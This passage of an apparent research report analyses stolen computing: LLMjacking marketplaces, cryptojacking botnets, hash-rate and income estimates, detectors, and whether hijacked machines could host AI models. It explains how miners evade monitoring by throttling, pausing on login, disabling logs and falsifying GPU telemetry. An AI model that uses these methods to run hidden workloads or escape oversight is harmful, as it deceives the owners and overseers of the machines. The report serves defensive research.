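According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), some buyers of stolen access had lost their own accounts for breaking a provider's rules, and others were in countries under sanctions. People in either group might pay for stolen access even if a legitimate account were cheap.

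*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a more organised trade. The researchers' honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Automated scanners looked for open AI servers, and within two to eight hours a second set of machines tested which models worked and how well they answered. These machines were linked to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal.

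Only some of the 35,000 sessions were part of this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. Many sessions may have been brief tests. Cohen and Fogel give no figures for the marketplace's customers or sales, and it's unclear how much of its supply came from open servers. An Ollama server could supply only the open models installed on it. To offer commercial models, the marketplace would have needed stolen accounts or open gateways such as LiteLLM.

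The discounts help explain why thieves might prefer inference to mining. At Lang's ratio of 53 to 1, a thief who mines on a victim's cloud account earns about 2 cents for each dollar of computing. A marketplace that sells stolen inference at a 40–60% discount takes in 40 to 60 cents for each dollar at the normal price, or 20 to 30 times as much. However, a thief selling inference has to find buyers, whereas a miner can always sell Monero. The thief may also have to share the money with whoever found the account and whoever runs the marketplace. The comparison doesn't apply to a small open model on a hijacked server, because similar models are cheap or free elsewhere.

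### Installing a model on a hijacked machine

None of the mining operations from Smominru to PoeLLM is an example of thieves installing their own AI model on a victim's hardware. That includes the attacks on Ray clusters, even though those machines were already set up for AI work. CARBONATO's agent used a model that ran elsewhere. The fake model that Rogue Authority describes delivered a miner.

A thief could easily overlook this option, because the alternatives take less work. A stolen account gives access to stronger models than most hijacked machines could run, and an open Ollama server usually has a model on it already. The attacker in Clark's case did first ask for an unusual model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama with its safety training removed. Clark doesn't report whether the server had that model or whether the attacker tried to install it.

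Such an installation might also be hard to recognise. A large AI model would stand out on an office PC, but the owner of a server that already runs several models could easily mistake an intruder's model for a colleague's.

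## How much computing power the thieves extracted

Six of the cases have enough figures to estimate the thieves' hash rate at a particular time, and five of those date from 2018 or 2019. The cloud and AI cases are mostly newer and often involve more powerful machines, but nobody seems to have published a hash rate for any of them.

### The cases on one scale

An empty cell means that nobody has published the figure or enough information to work it out.

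| Case | Machines counted | XMR per day | Share of network | Hash rate | Duration | Dollars earned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru, January 2018 | 526,000 | 24 | 0.6% | 3.75 MH/s | over 8 months | $2.8–3.6 million | Good: sinkhole and pool payments |
| Same botnet (MyKings), late 2019 | 45,000 | 5 | 0.3% | 1.0 or 3.2 MH/s | since 2016 | $300 a day | Fair |
| 2,235 Monero campaigns | | 450 | 4.4% of all coins | | 4.5 years | $58 million | Good for coins |
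| Unit 42's wallets, mid-2018 | | 138 | about 4% | 19.5 MH/s | | $144–175 million | Good for hash rate |
| USA-138, 2018 | 13,000 addresses | | 0.3% | 1.25 MH/s | | $651,000 | Fair: one reading |
| Coinhive, spring 2018 | | 45 | 1.2% | 5.5 MH/s | 18 months | $150,000 a month | Very good |
| MikroTik routers | 460,618 at peak | | | | 9 months | under $460,000 a month | Poor for income |
| Kinsing | | | | | since late 2019 | | Poor |
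| TeamTNT | 10,000 | | | | since late 2019 | $8,100 | Known wallets only |
| Supercomputers, 2020 | | | | | | | Poor |
| Parks, 2021 | | | | | 8 months | nearly $1 million | Good: court case |
| Ukrainian suspect | 1,500 accounts | | | | over 2 years | over $2 million | Fair: police statement |
| Proxy banned by Akamai's action, 2025 | | 0.3 | 0.06% | 3.3 MH/s | | $26,000 a year | Good |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | | | | | about 14 months | | Poor |
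| ComfyUI campaign, 2026 | 97 in one round | | | | | | Fair: attacker's logs |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | 3,400 | | | | since April | | Good for machines |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some computing power more than once. Unit 42's wallets and the 2,235 campaigns come largely from the same malware, and both include USA-138. The 450 XMR a day is an average, which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil give as 13,700 XMR a month. The amount varied widely from year to year.

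MyKings has two hash rates because its figures date from around the time Monero switched to RandomX. FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days* (2019) reports a network rate of 309 MH/s (309 million guesses per second) before the switch and 952 MH/s a week later. The 2025 proxy's share is based on an assumed network rate of 5.54 GH/s (5.54 billion guesses per second), from WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* page.

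### From hash rates to processors

The RandomX developers tested the same processors on the last version of CryptoNight and on RandomX. SChernykh's *RandomX v2 testing* adds a much newer processor:

| Processor | CryptoNight | RandomX |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i3-3220, two-core desktop | 42 H/s | 510 H/s |
| Intel i7-8550U, quad-core laptop | 200 H/s | 1,700 H/s |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1700, eight-core desktop | 520 H/s | 4,100 H/s |
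| Intel i9-9900K, eight-core desktop | 660 H/s | 5,770 H/s |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, 16-core desktop | | 27,186 H/s |

Dividing an operation's hash rate by one of these figures gives the number of processors that would match it if they did nothing but mine. For Smominru and the laptop processor:

- processors needed = 3,750,000 / 200 = 18,750
- processors per counted host = 18,750 / 526,000 = 0.036

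So each counted host delivered, on average, 3.6% of what one laptop processor could. Biasini and colleagues assumed a slower typical PC, at 125 H/s, so Smominru equalled 30,000 of those. ServeTheHome measured 1,585 H/s on a server with four Xeon E7-8870 v3 processors, and about 2,400 such servers would have matched the botnet.

The next table uses the same laptop processor throughout. Its desktop column uses the Ryzen 7 1700 for 2018 and 2019 and the Ryzen 9 9950X for 2025.

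| Case | Laptop processors | Desktop processors | Machines counted per laptop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's wallets | 97,500 | 37,500 | |
| Coinhive | 27,500 | 10,600 | |
| Smominru | 18,750 | 7,200 | 28 |
| USA-138 | 6,250 | 2,400 | 2 |
| MyKings, if before RandomX | 5,200 | 2,000 | 9 |
| MyKings, if after RandomX | 1,900 | 770 | 24 |
| Proxy banned in 2025 | 1,900 | 120 | |

These figures are rough. One contributor to SChernykh's tests got 6,788 H/s from a 12-core processor with the benchmark program, but about a third more, 9,122 H/s, from the same machine with an ordinary mining program. The tests also use tuned settings, some of which require full control of the computer.

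The 2025 proxy had nearly the same hash rate as Smominru but a tenth of its processing power, because processors make 8 to 12 times as many guesses per second on RandomX as on the algorithm Smominru used. The proxy earned 3.7 cents a day per laptop processor, compared with 45 cents for Smominru, which earned $8,500 a day in total.

The switch to RandomX probably helped botnets whose machines had enough memory. The network's hash rate tripled in a week, but the laptop processor's hash rate rose to 8.5 times its previous level, so the laptop's share of new coins would have grown almost threefold. Much of the earlier network presumably ran on graphics cards and other hardware that does poorly on RandomX.

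### Why hashes don't convert into AI computing

AI developers usually measure computing in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of decimal numbers that make up most of the work in training or running a model. A RandomX hash includes such operations, but there is no fixed rate for converting hashes into floating-point operations.

To compute one hash, a processor runs a loop of 256 random instructions 16,384 times, for a total of about 4.2 million instructions, plus some encryption steps. Only some of the instructions are floating-point operations. The rest include whole-number arithmetic, branches and memory writes.

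Memory also limits how fast a processor can compute hashes. On every pass through the loop, it reads 64 bytes from an unpredictable place in a 2 GiB table, which is too big to fit in the fast memory on most chips. The RandomX design notes put the limit for ordinary memory at about 25 million random reads per second for each bank group, a section that the processor can address separately:

- maximum hash rate per bank group = 25,000,000 / 16,384 = about 1,500 H/s

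Doubling a chip's arithmetic units wouldn't raise this limit. Each mining task also needs 2 MiB of the processor's built-in memory, so a chip can run out of this memory before it runs out of cores. CryptoNight had a similar requirement.

SChernykh's tests of RandomX 2.0, the proposed replacement, show that hashes per second are only loosely linked to operations per second. Each hash in the new version takes 53% more operations, partly to use time that processors now spend waiting for memory. The Ryzen 9 9950X still computes almost as many hashes per second as before, so it performs about 183 billion operations a second instead of 121 billion. On an older laptop processor, the i7-8650U, the hash rate falls by 23%.

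Graphics cards show even more clearly that Monero hash rates are a poor measure of AI computing power. The RandomX developers expected AMD's Vega 56 to mine about as fast as a quad-core processor, although the card can do roughly ten trillion floating-point operations a second, more than twenty times as many as the processor. Converting the card's hash rate into AI computing at the processor's rate would therefore miss more than 95% of its capacity.

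A better method is to convert the hash rate into a number of processors of a known type and then look up their floating-point speed. This gives the capacity of the hardware, which may be far more than the miner used. It also requires knowing what hardware the victims had, which published reports rarely include.

### What each hijacked machine yielded

| Type of machine | Hash rate per machine | Share of a laptop processor |
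|---|---|---|
| Windows PCs and small servers in a sinkhole count (Smominru) | 7 H/s | 3.6% |
| Addresses that connected to a pool (USA-138) | up to 96 H/s | up to 48% |
| Browser with a mining page open (Coinhive) | 20–100 H/s | 10–50% |
| The same browser over a whole day, with one three-minute visit | 0.04–0.2 H/s | 0.02–0.1% |
| Cloud servers | | |
| GPU clusters | | |

A browser was a fairly productive miner while the page was open. But matching one laptop processor mining around the clock would have taken 1,000 to 5,000 people, each visiting for three minutes a day. Coinhive needed enormous audiences to reach a hash rate only about 50% higher than Smominru's.

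Only the potential yield of cloud servers is known. Kryptex's *Intel XEON E5 2680v4* lists that 14-core server processor at 6,800 H/s on RandomX. The processor can run 28 tasks at once, and cloud providers commonly sell each of those slots as one virtual processor. A customer with two virtual processors would have about 490 H/s, less than a third of the laptop's rate, so hijacking a cloud server doesn't necessarily give a thief a powerful machine. TeamTNT's known wallets received 81 cents for each device the group allegedly reached.

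GPU clusters have the most computing power per machine, but little of that power would show up in Monero payments. The ShadowRay and ComfyUI attackers used GPUs to mine other cryptocurrencies, and nobody has published their GPU hash rates.

Headline counts of infected machines overstate the thieves' computing power because they include machines that are no longer active and count slow machines the same as fast ones. The total number of infections was a little over four times the number active at one time for MyKings and PoeLLM, more than seven times for Bondnet and about nine times for ZeroAccess. Differences in speed between machines can be much larger. In SChernykh's tests, a Core 2 Quad, a 2007 desktop processor, reached 455 H/s, so it would take 60 of them to match one Ryzen 9 9950X. Smominru's ratio of 28 counted hosts to one laptop processor reflects both effects, along with the victims'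 own workloads and any throttling.

### How large illicit Monero mining could be in late 2026

EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) puts the network's hash rate at 7.17 GH/s on October 26. Nobody knows what share of it is illicit, so the table shows what different shares would be worth. The block reward of 0.6 XMR every two minutes (432 XMR a day) comes from MiningBoard's *Monero Hashrate*, and the price of $388 in May 2026 comes from CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart*.

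| Assumed illicit share | Hash rate | i7-8550U laptop processors | Ryzen 9 9950X processors | XMR per day | Income per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 MH/s | 42,000 | 2,600 | 4.3 | $0.6 million |
| 2% | 143 MH/s | 84,000 | 5,300 | 8.6 | $1.2 million |
| 5% | 359 MH/s | 211,000 | 13,200 | 21.6 | $3.1 million |
| 10% | 717 MH/s | 422,000 | 26,400 | 43.2 | $6.1 million |

Hijacked computers seem most likely to supply between 1% and 5% of the network's computing power. The computers mining for the wallets that Unit 42 checked in 2018 had the combined power of 97,500 laptop processors. That many processors would produce 166 MH/s on RandomX, or 2.3% of the network's total in October 2026. Victims have newer computers now, which could double that share. But the operations that researchers have described recently are small, and it would take more than 20 the size of the 2025 proxy to reach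 1%.

The 10% row allows for mining that researchers can't see. Illicit mining may have come close to that level before. According to *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, Coinhive reported that it briefly had 5% of the network in September 2017, and mining malware would have added to that.

New hardware could also have reduced the thieves' share. WhatToMine lists the Antminer X5, a specialised Monero miner from 2023 that computes 212,000 hashes per second, the same as 125 of the laptop processors. But the X5 is a smaller advance than the specialised machines that ended Bitcoin mining on ordinary computers. It computes 157 hashes per joule of electricity, fewer than the 199 computed by a Ryzen 9 9950X desktop processor limited to 100 watts.

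The network's hash rate also changes a lot within a year. Kryptex's *Monero XMR Network Hashrate* showed 4.91 GH/s on July 25, and at that level the hash rates and processor counts in the table would be about a third lower. The incomes depend mainly on Monero's price and would be 57% higher at the $609 that MiningBoard lists.

The supercomputer ARCHER could have produced about 50 MH/s, so illicit mining at 1% to 5% of the network would equal the output of between 1.4 and 7 ARCHERs. If researchers counted the machines involved the way Proofpoint counted Smominru's, and each host yielded as little, they would report between 1.2 million and 5.9 million infected computers.

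### Errors in both directions

Estimates based on payments miss every wallet that researchers haven't found. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil set a strict test for malware to avoid false alarms, knowing that it would exclude some real miners. Private pools and proxies hide other wallets.

The traced total could be well below the real one, because some pools don't publish payments. The researchers had payment figures for 2,532 wallets but none for the 4,980 email accounts at minergate. If each email account had earned as much as the average wallet, malware's share of all Monero would have been 13% instead of 4.4%. That is an extreme assumption, because a few wallets earned most of the coins and some of the accounts may have mined other currencies.

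Payments also leave out some of the stolen computing, including the unpaid work of outdated miners. Some mining programs spend 2–5% of their time working for the program's developer unless the user turns this off. The researchers excluded the developers' wallets, so the payments they counted don't reflect that work.

Other errors make the payment totals too high. The researchers treated any wallet found in malware as illicit, but antivirus products often flag ordinary mining programs as malware too. They used a list of known mining programs to exclude these, but any developer's wallet they missed would have added honest miners' donations to the total. These errors probably add less to the totals than the hidden wallets would, so the true hash rates are more likely above the estimates than below them.

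Machine counts are mostly too high, because they include computers that were counted more than once or are no longer infected. Dividing a hash rate that is too low by a machine count that is too high understates the yield per machine on both counts. Smominru's 3.6% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical value for a machine that was actually mining.

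## How the load was noticed

Mining makes a computer slower, hotter and more expensive to run, and the mining software has to stay in contact with a server elsewhere. Different people can see each of these signs. The first to notice was sometimes the person using the machine and sometimes a stranger.

### Who noticed first

Users notice heat, fan noise and slow programs. Visitors caught The Pirate Bay mining on their computers three days after Coinhive opened. Relying on users to notice works much less well for servers, because nobody sits in front of them.

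Administrators notice mining through processor use and slow or failed jobs. Perfctl is malware that mines Monero on Linux servers, and Aqua Security's *perfctl* reported in 2024 that it had been spreading for three to four years. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Security experts claim new 'Perfctl' malware could pose a risk* quotes an administrator who came across it in April 2023. Monitoring software had alerted the administrator to a processor running at 100%, but the load stopped whenever they logged in.

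Whoever pays for the computing may notice the bill. Charles Parks's cloud providers questioned his unusual usage and unpaid balances, although he put them off for months. A smaller bill is easier to miss. The US Department of Justice says that Joshua Armbrust mined Ether on the cloud account of his former employer, Digital River, between December 2020 and May 2021. This cost the company over $45,000 and earned him a little over $7,000. The cost averaged about $250 a day, which might not stand out at a global payment company. The department doesn't explain how Digital River found out.

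Electricity bills are a weaker signal still. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an extra draw of 35 watts on a desktop computer, which would add about $3 a month to the bill if it ran around the clock. None of the main cases, from Smominru to PoeLLM, seems to have been discovered through an electricity bill.

Network staff can see where a machine sends its data. Tekiner and colleagues describe an Italian bank where a security company noticed unusual traffic to a known botnet and traced it to a Bitcoin miner. A firewall alert also led to the discovery of ROME's mining.

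Security software sometimes recognises the miner itself. According to Slashdot's *Thousands of Linux Systems Infected By Stealthy Malware Since 2021*, some antivirus products detected perfctl, but it came back after administrators removed it.

Outsiders may notice a miner before the victim does. The US Department of Defense learned of a miner on its servers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. The miner had earned 35.4 XMR by then, according to Tekiner and colleagues.

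Outsiders found most of the large botnets in the published record, partly because security companies publish what they find, while an administrator who discovers a miner on one server usually has no reason to tell anyone.

### What a thief gains and loses by throttling

A miner limited to a quarter of a machine's capacity needs four times as many machines to produce the same number of hashes. Throttling therefore pays only if it makes each machine much less likely to be lost. Let *h* be a machine's full hash rate, *r* the fraction the miner uses and *p* the chance of losing the machine on any given day. Then:

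- machines needed = target hash rate / (*r* × *h*)
- average time before losing a machine = 1 / *p* days
- total output per machine = *r* × *h* / *p*

Suppose a thief wants the output of 1,000 machines running at full speed and loses 5% of the machines a day. The table compares this with two possible results of throttling each machine to a quarter of full speed.

| | Full speed | Quarter speed, small benefit | Quarter speed, large benefit |
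|---|---|---|---|
| Machines needed | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of losing a machine each day | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Machines to replace each day | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Output per machine, in full-speed days | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |

A thief who throttles the miner to quarter speed breaks even if the daily loss of machines falls from 5% to 1.25%. That may be impossible, because thieves also lose machines for reasons unrelated to the load. An owner may install an update or replace the computer, or a rival may take it over. If such events alone remove 2% of the machines a day, a miner at quarter speed would do less work in total than one at full speed, even if nobody ever noticed the slower one.

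Infecting more machines also gives more people a chance to expose the whole operation. If each victim has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sending a copy of the miner to researchers, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 victims and 98% with 4,000. Victims of a quieter miner would presumably send in fewer copies, which would offset some or all of this increase.

Many operators throttle anyway. Tekiner and colleagues searched the code of 6,269 websites with mining scripts and found that 1,384 (22%) used the same setting to limit the miner to a small part of the processor. Operators who owned the sites may just have wanted to avoid annoying visitors.

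A thief who mines only when nobody is logged in loses much less output. Aqua Security found that perfctl stops its miner when someone logs in to the server and waits until the server is idle again. If administrators are logged in for an hour a day, the thief loses about 4% of the output. Pausing hides the load from a person who logs in to check, but not from software that records processor use all day, as the administrator's post from April 2023 shows.

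In May 2026, the security company Group-IB described a Monero miner that normally allowed only one copy of itself on a machine, to avoid an overload that might crash the server or alert its owner. Its operators could also set it to mine at the highest possible hash rate, which made the system less stable.

### How well detectors work in tests

Researchers have built many programs to detect mining. Tekiner and colleagues reviewed those published by early 2021 and found that nearly all reported close to perfect results. But only five of the papers gave the date of their data, and only two considered how much the detector would burden a user's computer.

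One approach uses a processor's built-in performance counters, which count events such as fetching data from slow memory. Mining repeats the same kind of calculation endlessly, so its counts form a recognisable pattern. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) proposes such a detector, and Tekiner and colleagues list its accuracy as 98.7% in a test with miners and everyday programs. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that reading the counters requires administrator rights.

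The same approach has done worse on malware in general. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 types of classifier on equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples. One of them, a simple neural network, was right 82% of the time with 16 counters and 77% with two. The two-counter result matters because a processor can track only two to eight kinds of event at once. The paper also reviews two problems in earlier work. Some researchers tested their detectors on the same programs they had used for training, and one detector raised false alarms about ordinary software that used the processor heavily.

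In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They ran 123 real samples of mining malware on 50 virtual machines alongside busy web servers and databases. Their detector first looks for suspicious machines, then for the program responsible. It achieved F1 scores of 96% and 92% on these two tasks. F1 combines the share of miners caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

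Park and colleagues also compared detectors on throttled miners. A detector based on processor use scored 98% when the miner used half the processor or more, but only 33% when it used a quarter or less. Their own detector stayed at about 98% throughout. A throttled miner still makes the same kinds of request, only less often. This is the best evidence that throttling needn't hide a miner from a detector that measures more than the load.

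These scores probably overstate how well the detector would do against unfamiliar malware. For the first task, the researchers trained it on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested it on the last 90, so it had already been trained on the miners it had to recognise. Of the 123 samples, 100 belonged to one malware family, Sysrv, and none of the three Kinsing samples ran. The harmless programs didn't include scientific computing or video processing, which are more likely to look like mining.

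Detectors that watch the network don't need any software on the hijacked machine. For *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) mined seven cryptocurrencies on a controlled network and recorded the encrypted traffic. They couldn't read the messages, but they could recognize mining by the packet sizes. More than half of the mining packets were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than 10% of ordinary packets. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.99.

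It then contacts each suspicious address as a miner would and checks whether the address responds like a mining pool. Of 149 known pool addresses, 147 did. Shi and colleagues say this check cuts false alarms to below 5%, from an industry average of about 30%. The 30% isn't a measurement of their own detector on the same traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how much the check itself achieved.

Two studies used the readings that Nvidia GPUs report about their own operation. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared six workloads on one GPU. A program standing in for a miner held the GPU's clock at a fixed speed that didn't match the reported utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made 1,404 test runs on nine GPU models and distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2%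 accuracy. The other work included 36 mining runs, but the study didn't measure how well its detector recognises mining.

The researchers in all these studies ran the test programs themselves, so none shows how a detector performs in an organisation where nobody knows in advance which machines are mining. The exception is browser mining, which Musch and colleagues found on almost 2,000 real websites using processor load.

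False alarms become a much bigger problem outside the laboratory because few machines are mining. In a company where 10 of 10,000 computers are hijacked, a detector that catches 99% of hijacked computers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones. The same detector would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of hijacked and clean computers. A second check like the one in *CryptoCatch* could make the detector usable.

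### Records that an intruder can't change

An intruder with full control of a machine can change what the machine reports about itself, as SANSAR's false GPU readings showed. Aqua Security found that perfctl installs altered versions of standard tools that hide its activity, and prevents the server from recording the malware's network traffic. Sangfor's *The Parasite in the Server Room* describes attackers who modified the Linux kernel to hide the miner from the list of running programs. The operators in the May 2026 campaign turned off logging.

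Better analysis of the same readings doesn't solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on nobody tampering with the GPU's figures. Records kept outside the machine are safer, but each has gaps:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter outside the machine | A heavy load on a machine that should be idle | Whether the load is mining or legitimate work |
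| Cooling system | Extra heat over hours or days | Which machine is responsible |
| Firewall or network logs | Contact with a pool, or small messages at regular intervals | A proxy that nobody has identified |
| Cloud bill | New machines and added capacity | Mining on a server the customer already pays for |

If a server's eight GPUs each report a draw of 150 watts, or 1,200 watts in total, but a meter shows the server drawing 5,000 watts, the GPU readings are almost certainly wrong. Some research centres already have the equipment for this comparison. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes Grid'5000, which matches readings from external power meters to the processors' own estimates. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to check the GPU's power readings in 49 tests on a desktop computer.

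A meter for a whole building is much less useful, because one hijacked server adds too little to the total to stand out. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of a different kind of attack on GPUs, found that detection was limited with coarse power readings from the facility and substantially better with dedicated sensors close to the hardware. Cooling records have the same weakness when many machines share a cooling system.

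Cloud customers usually have no access to such meters. Providers restrict detailed power readings because the readings can reveal what other customers are doing. A customer can still keep network logs outside the server. Group-IB also advises sending system logs elsewhere as they are written, so that an intruder can't delete them.

The amount of mining traffic is unlikely to raise suspicion. Tekiner and colleagues describe it as massive, but for Monero, Shi and colleagues recorded about 41 packets a minute from one pool, far less than someone watching a video would generate. The traffic's destination and regular pattern are better clues.

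### How long machines stay hijacked

The best figures on dwell time come from an attacker's logs. *The Vollgar Campaign* (Harpaz, 2020) describes a botnet that had been mining on Windows database servers since May 2018. The Vollgar figures in the table combine Harpaz's account with Help Net Security's *Are your MS SQL servers part of a cryptomining botnet?* Earlier sections cover the sources for MyKings and the routers.

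| Case | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vollgar | Infection of individual servers | 61.5% up to two days; almost 20% over a week |
| MyKings | Average infection, estimated from counts | 9 to 10 days, or about six weeks |
| MikroTik routers | Time until an address stopped returning a miner | Half within 18 days; 30% over 50 days |
| Digital River | Mining on one company's account | Up to six months |
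| WatchDog | Age of the campaign | Two years |
| Perfctl | Age of the campaign | Three to four years |

Most Vollgar infections were short, but the long ones probably produced most of the coins. If the three groups of servers stayed infected for an average of one, five and eleven days, the overall average would have been just under four days, and the fifth of servers infected longest would have supplied almost 60% of the total mining time. A botnet can therefore depend on a minority of poorly watched machines even if most owners remove the miner quickly.

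Harpaz also reports about 3,000 infections a day. Infections lasted four days on average, so roughly 11,000 servers would have been infected at once. The botnet can't have kept up that daily rate for long without many repeat infections. Only about half a million machines ran this database software, and it would have gone through all of them in less than six months. Harpaz found that 10% of victims were infected again, compared with a quarter of Smominru's.

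Even a short infection doesn't prove that someone noticed the load. The server may have dropped out of the attacker's logs because its owner reinstalled it for another reason or a rival attacker removed the miner. Help Net Security attributes the end of the infections to administrators and security teams, but the logs could hardly show who ended them.

### Does a long campaign mean that nobody noticed?

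A cryptojacking campaign can last for years even if every victim notices within a week, as long as its operators keep finding new machines. Vollgar lost servers and added new ones every day, according to Packet Storm's *A Crypto Mining Botnet Has Been Hijacking MSSQL Servers*. A campaign's age is therefore evidence of how easily its operators replace machines, but very weak evidence of how long each owner fails to notice. The same limit applies to WatchDog, which Park and colleagues use as an example of how hard cryptojacking is to detect in the cloud because it "operated undetected for two years".

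Others argue that owners notice miners but don't consider them worth much effort. TechTarget reports that security professionals generally consider mining malware noisy and easy to detect, and Sangfor warns companies not to dismiss it as a minor nuisance. That warning suggests some companies do, but nobody seems to have measured how many owners see the load and leave the miner running.

Perfctl's victims don't fit either explanation well. Aqua Security found posts about the malware on forums in many languages, including Spanish, Russian, Korean and Indonesian. The people posting had noticed the load and were bothered enough to ask for help. The malware survived on at least some of their servers because they couldn't remove it completely.

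There is also good evidence that some owners notice nothing. Vollgar's main control server was a hijacked machine in China, and nearly ten different backdoors gave attackers access to it. Harpaz found the malicious activity visible among its running tasks, yet the owners kept using it for their normal business. A Sangfor cartoon shows another possibility, in which a company mistakes a miner's load for growing demand and buys more hardware. The story is plausible but dramatised, and Sangfor doesn't identify a company where it happened.

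The record therefore supports a limited version of the first argument. A heavy load can go unnoticed for weeks or months on a machine that nobody watches closely, but many owners notice much sooner. We don't know how common each outcome is.

### The cases that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody eventually discovered, so it probably includes too many miners that were easy to notice. That is likely to make detection look easier than it is.

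Published research can miss a campaign even when its victims speak up. When Aqua Security caught perfctl on a honeypot, the company looked for earlier research on the malware and found none, although administrators had been discussing it in public. The campaign was already years old and had probably reached thousands of servers.

Attackers' logs, pool payments and sinkhole counts reduce the bias toward noticed infections because they also cover machines whose owners never noticed anything. But researchers can obtain these records only after finding the operation.

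Comparing two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many mining operations go undetected. Suppose one company finds 60 operations and another finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second company has found half of the first company's operations. If it also found half of all the others, the total is about 100. The two companies have found 80 between them, so both have missed about 20. The true number is probably higher, because an operation quiet enough to escape one company is also more likely to escape the other.

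## Which other workloads hijacked machines could carry

Mining is unusually easy to run on stolen machines, so a botnet that mines Monero well may be useless for other heavy computing. Password cracking is fairly similar to mining, but large AI models need far more memory, and training them or splitting them across machines also takes fast, steady connections. Most of the computers in a botnet like Smominru have neither the memory nor the connections.

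### Why mining suits stolen machines

A RandomX miner needs a little over 2 GiB of memory and a small piece of work from the pool. Each guess is independent, so the machines never have to communicate. If one disappears, the operator loses only the guesses it would have made later. The work contains no secrets, except perhaps a wallet address the operator would rather hide. The pool checks the results and pays for them, so the operator doesn't need customers.

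Password cracking starts with a stolen list of hashes, the scrambled forms in which websites store passwords. A program hashes one guess after another and looks for a match. A botnet operator can give each machine its own share of the guesses, but if a machine goes offline, another has to repeat its share. The operator must also put the stolen hashes on strangers' computers, and earns nothing until somebody uses or buys a recovered password.

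| | Mining | Password cracking | AI inference | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | About 2 GiB | Usually little | The whole model, or a part on each machine | Several times the size of the model, in total |
| Communication between machines | None | None | None if the model fits on one machine, otherwise for every token | Frequent and heavy |
| Effect of losing a machine | Fewer guesses | Another machine repeats its share | A split model stops until another machine takes over | Lost work, and sometimes a delay for the whole group |
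| Data the machine's owner could find | Wallet or proxy address | Stolen hashes and recovered passwords | Prompts and answers | Training data and part or all of the model |
| Payment | Automatic | Depends on the passwords | Requires users or buyers | None until the model is useful |

### How much memory a model needs

A thief wouldn't have to steal a model in order to run one. As Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that hold most of what it has learned. Anyone with sufficient hardware can then run it. The weights take up this much space:

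- memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB. *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, estimates that the model needs at least 1,680 GB of GPU memory. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or groups of parameters, for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so they all have to be in memory.

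The table compares Kimi K3 with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model whose 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits each. The memory sizes of the PC and the server are assumed, and the calculation generously treats all of that memory as available.

| Machine | Memory | Machines needed for Kimi K3 | Machines needed for Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC | 16 GB | 105 | 4 |
| Server | 256 GB | 7 | 1 |
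| One A100 GPU | 80 GB | 21 | 1 |
| Node with eight H200 GPUs | 1,128 GB | 2 | 1 |

Even the node with eight H200s is too small for Kimi K3. vLLM recommends two such nodes joined by InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, though eight newer GPUs with more memory, such as GB300s, are enough. Other recent models are smaller, such as the French one that Stanciuc (2026) covers in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 500 GB, which would fit on one H200 node but need at least 32 office PCs.

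Many hijacked PCs could run a small model. The attacker in Clark's case requested models with four to eight billion parameters, which would fit in 2 to 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. Qwen3.6-27B would need 13.5 GB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB PC. It would also be slow, because the processor has to read all the weights for every token. At a typical memory read speed of 50 GB a second, the PC would produce fewer than four tokens a second, and its owner could hardly use it for anything else.

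### Splitting one model across many machines

If a model is too big for one machine, several machines can each hold some of its layers. Each does its part of the calculation for a token and sends the result to the next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured how slow connections affected a 30-billion-parameter model running on three machines, each with a powerful consumer GPU. Communication took 17.8% of the running time in a data centre and 56.6% when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, although each machine still sent only 416 KB per step.

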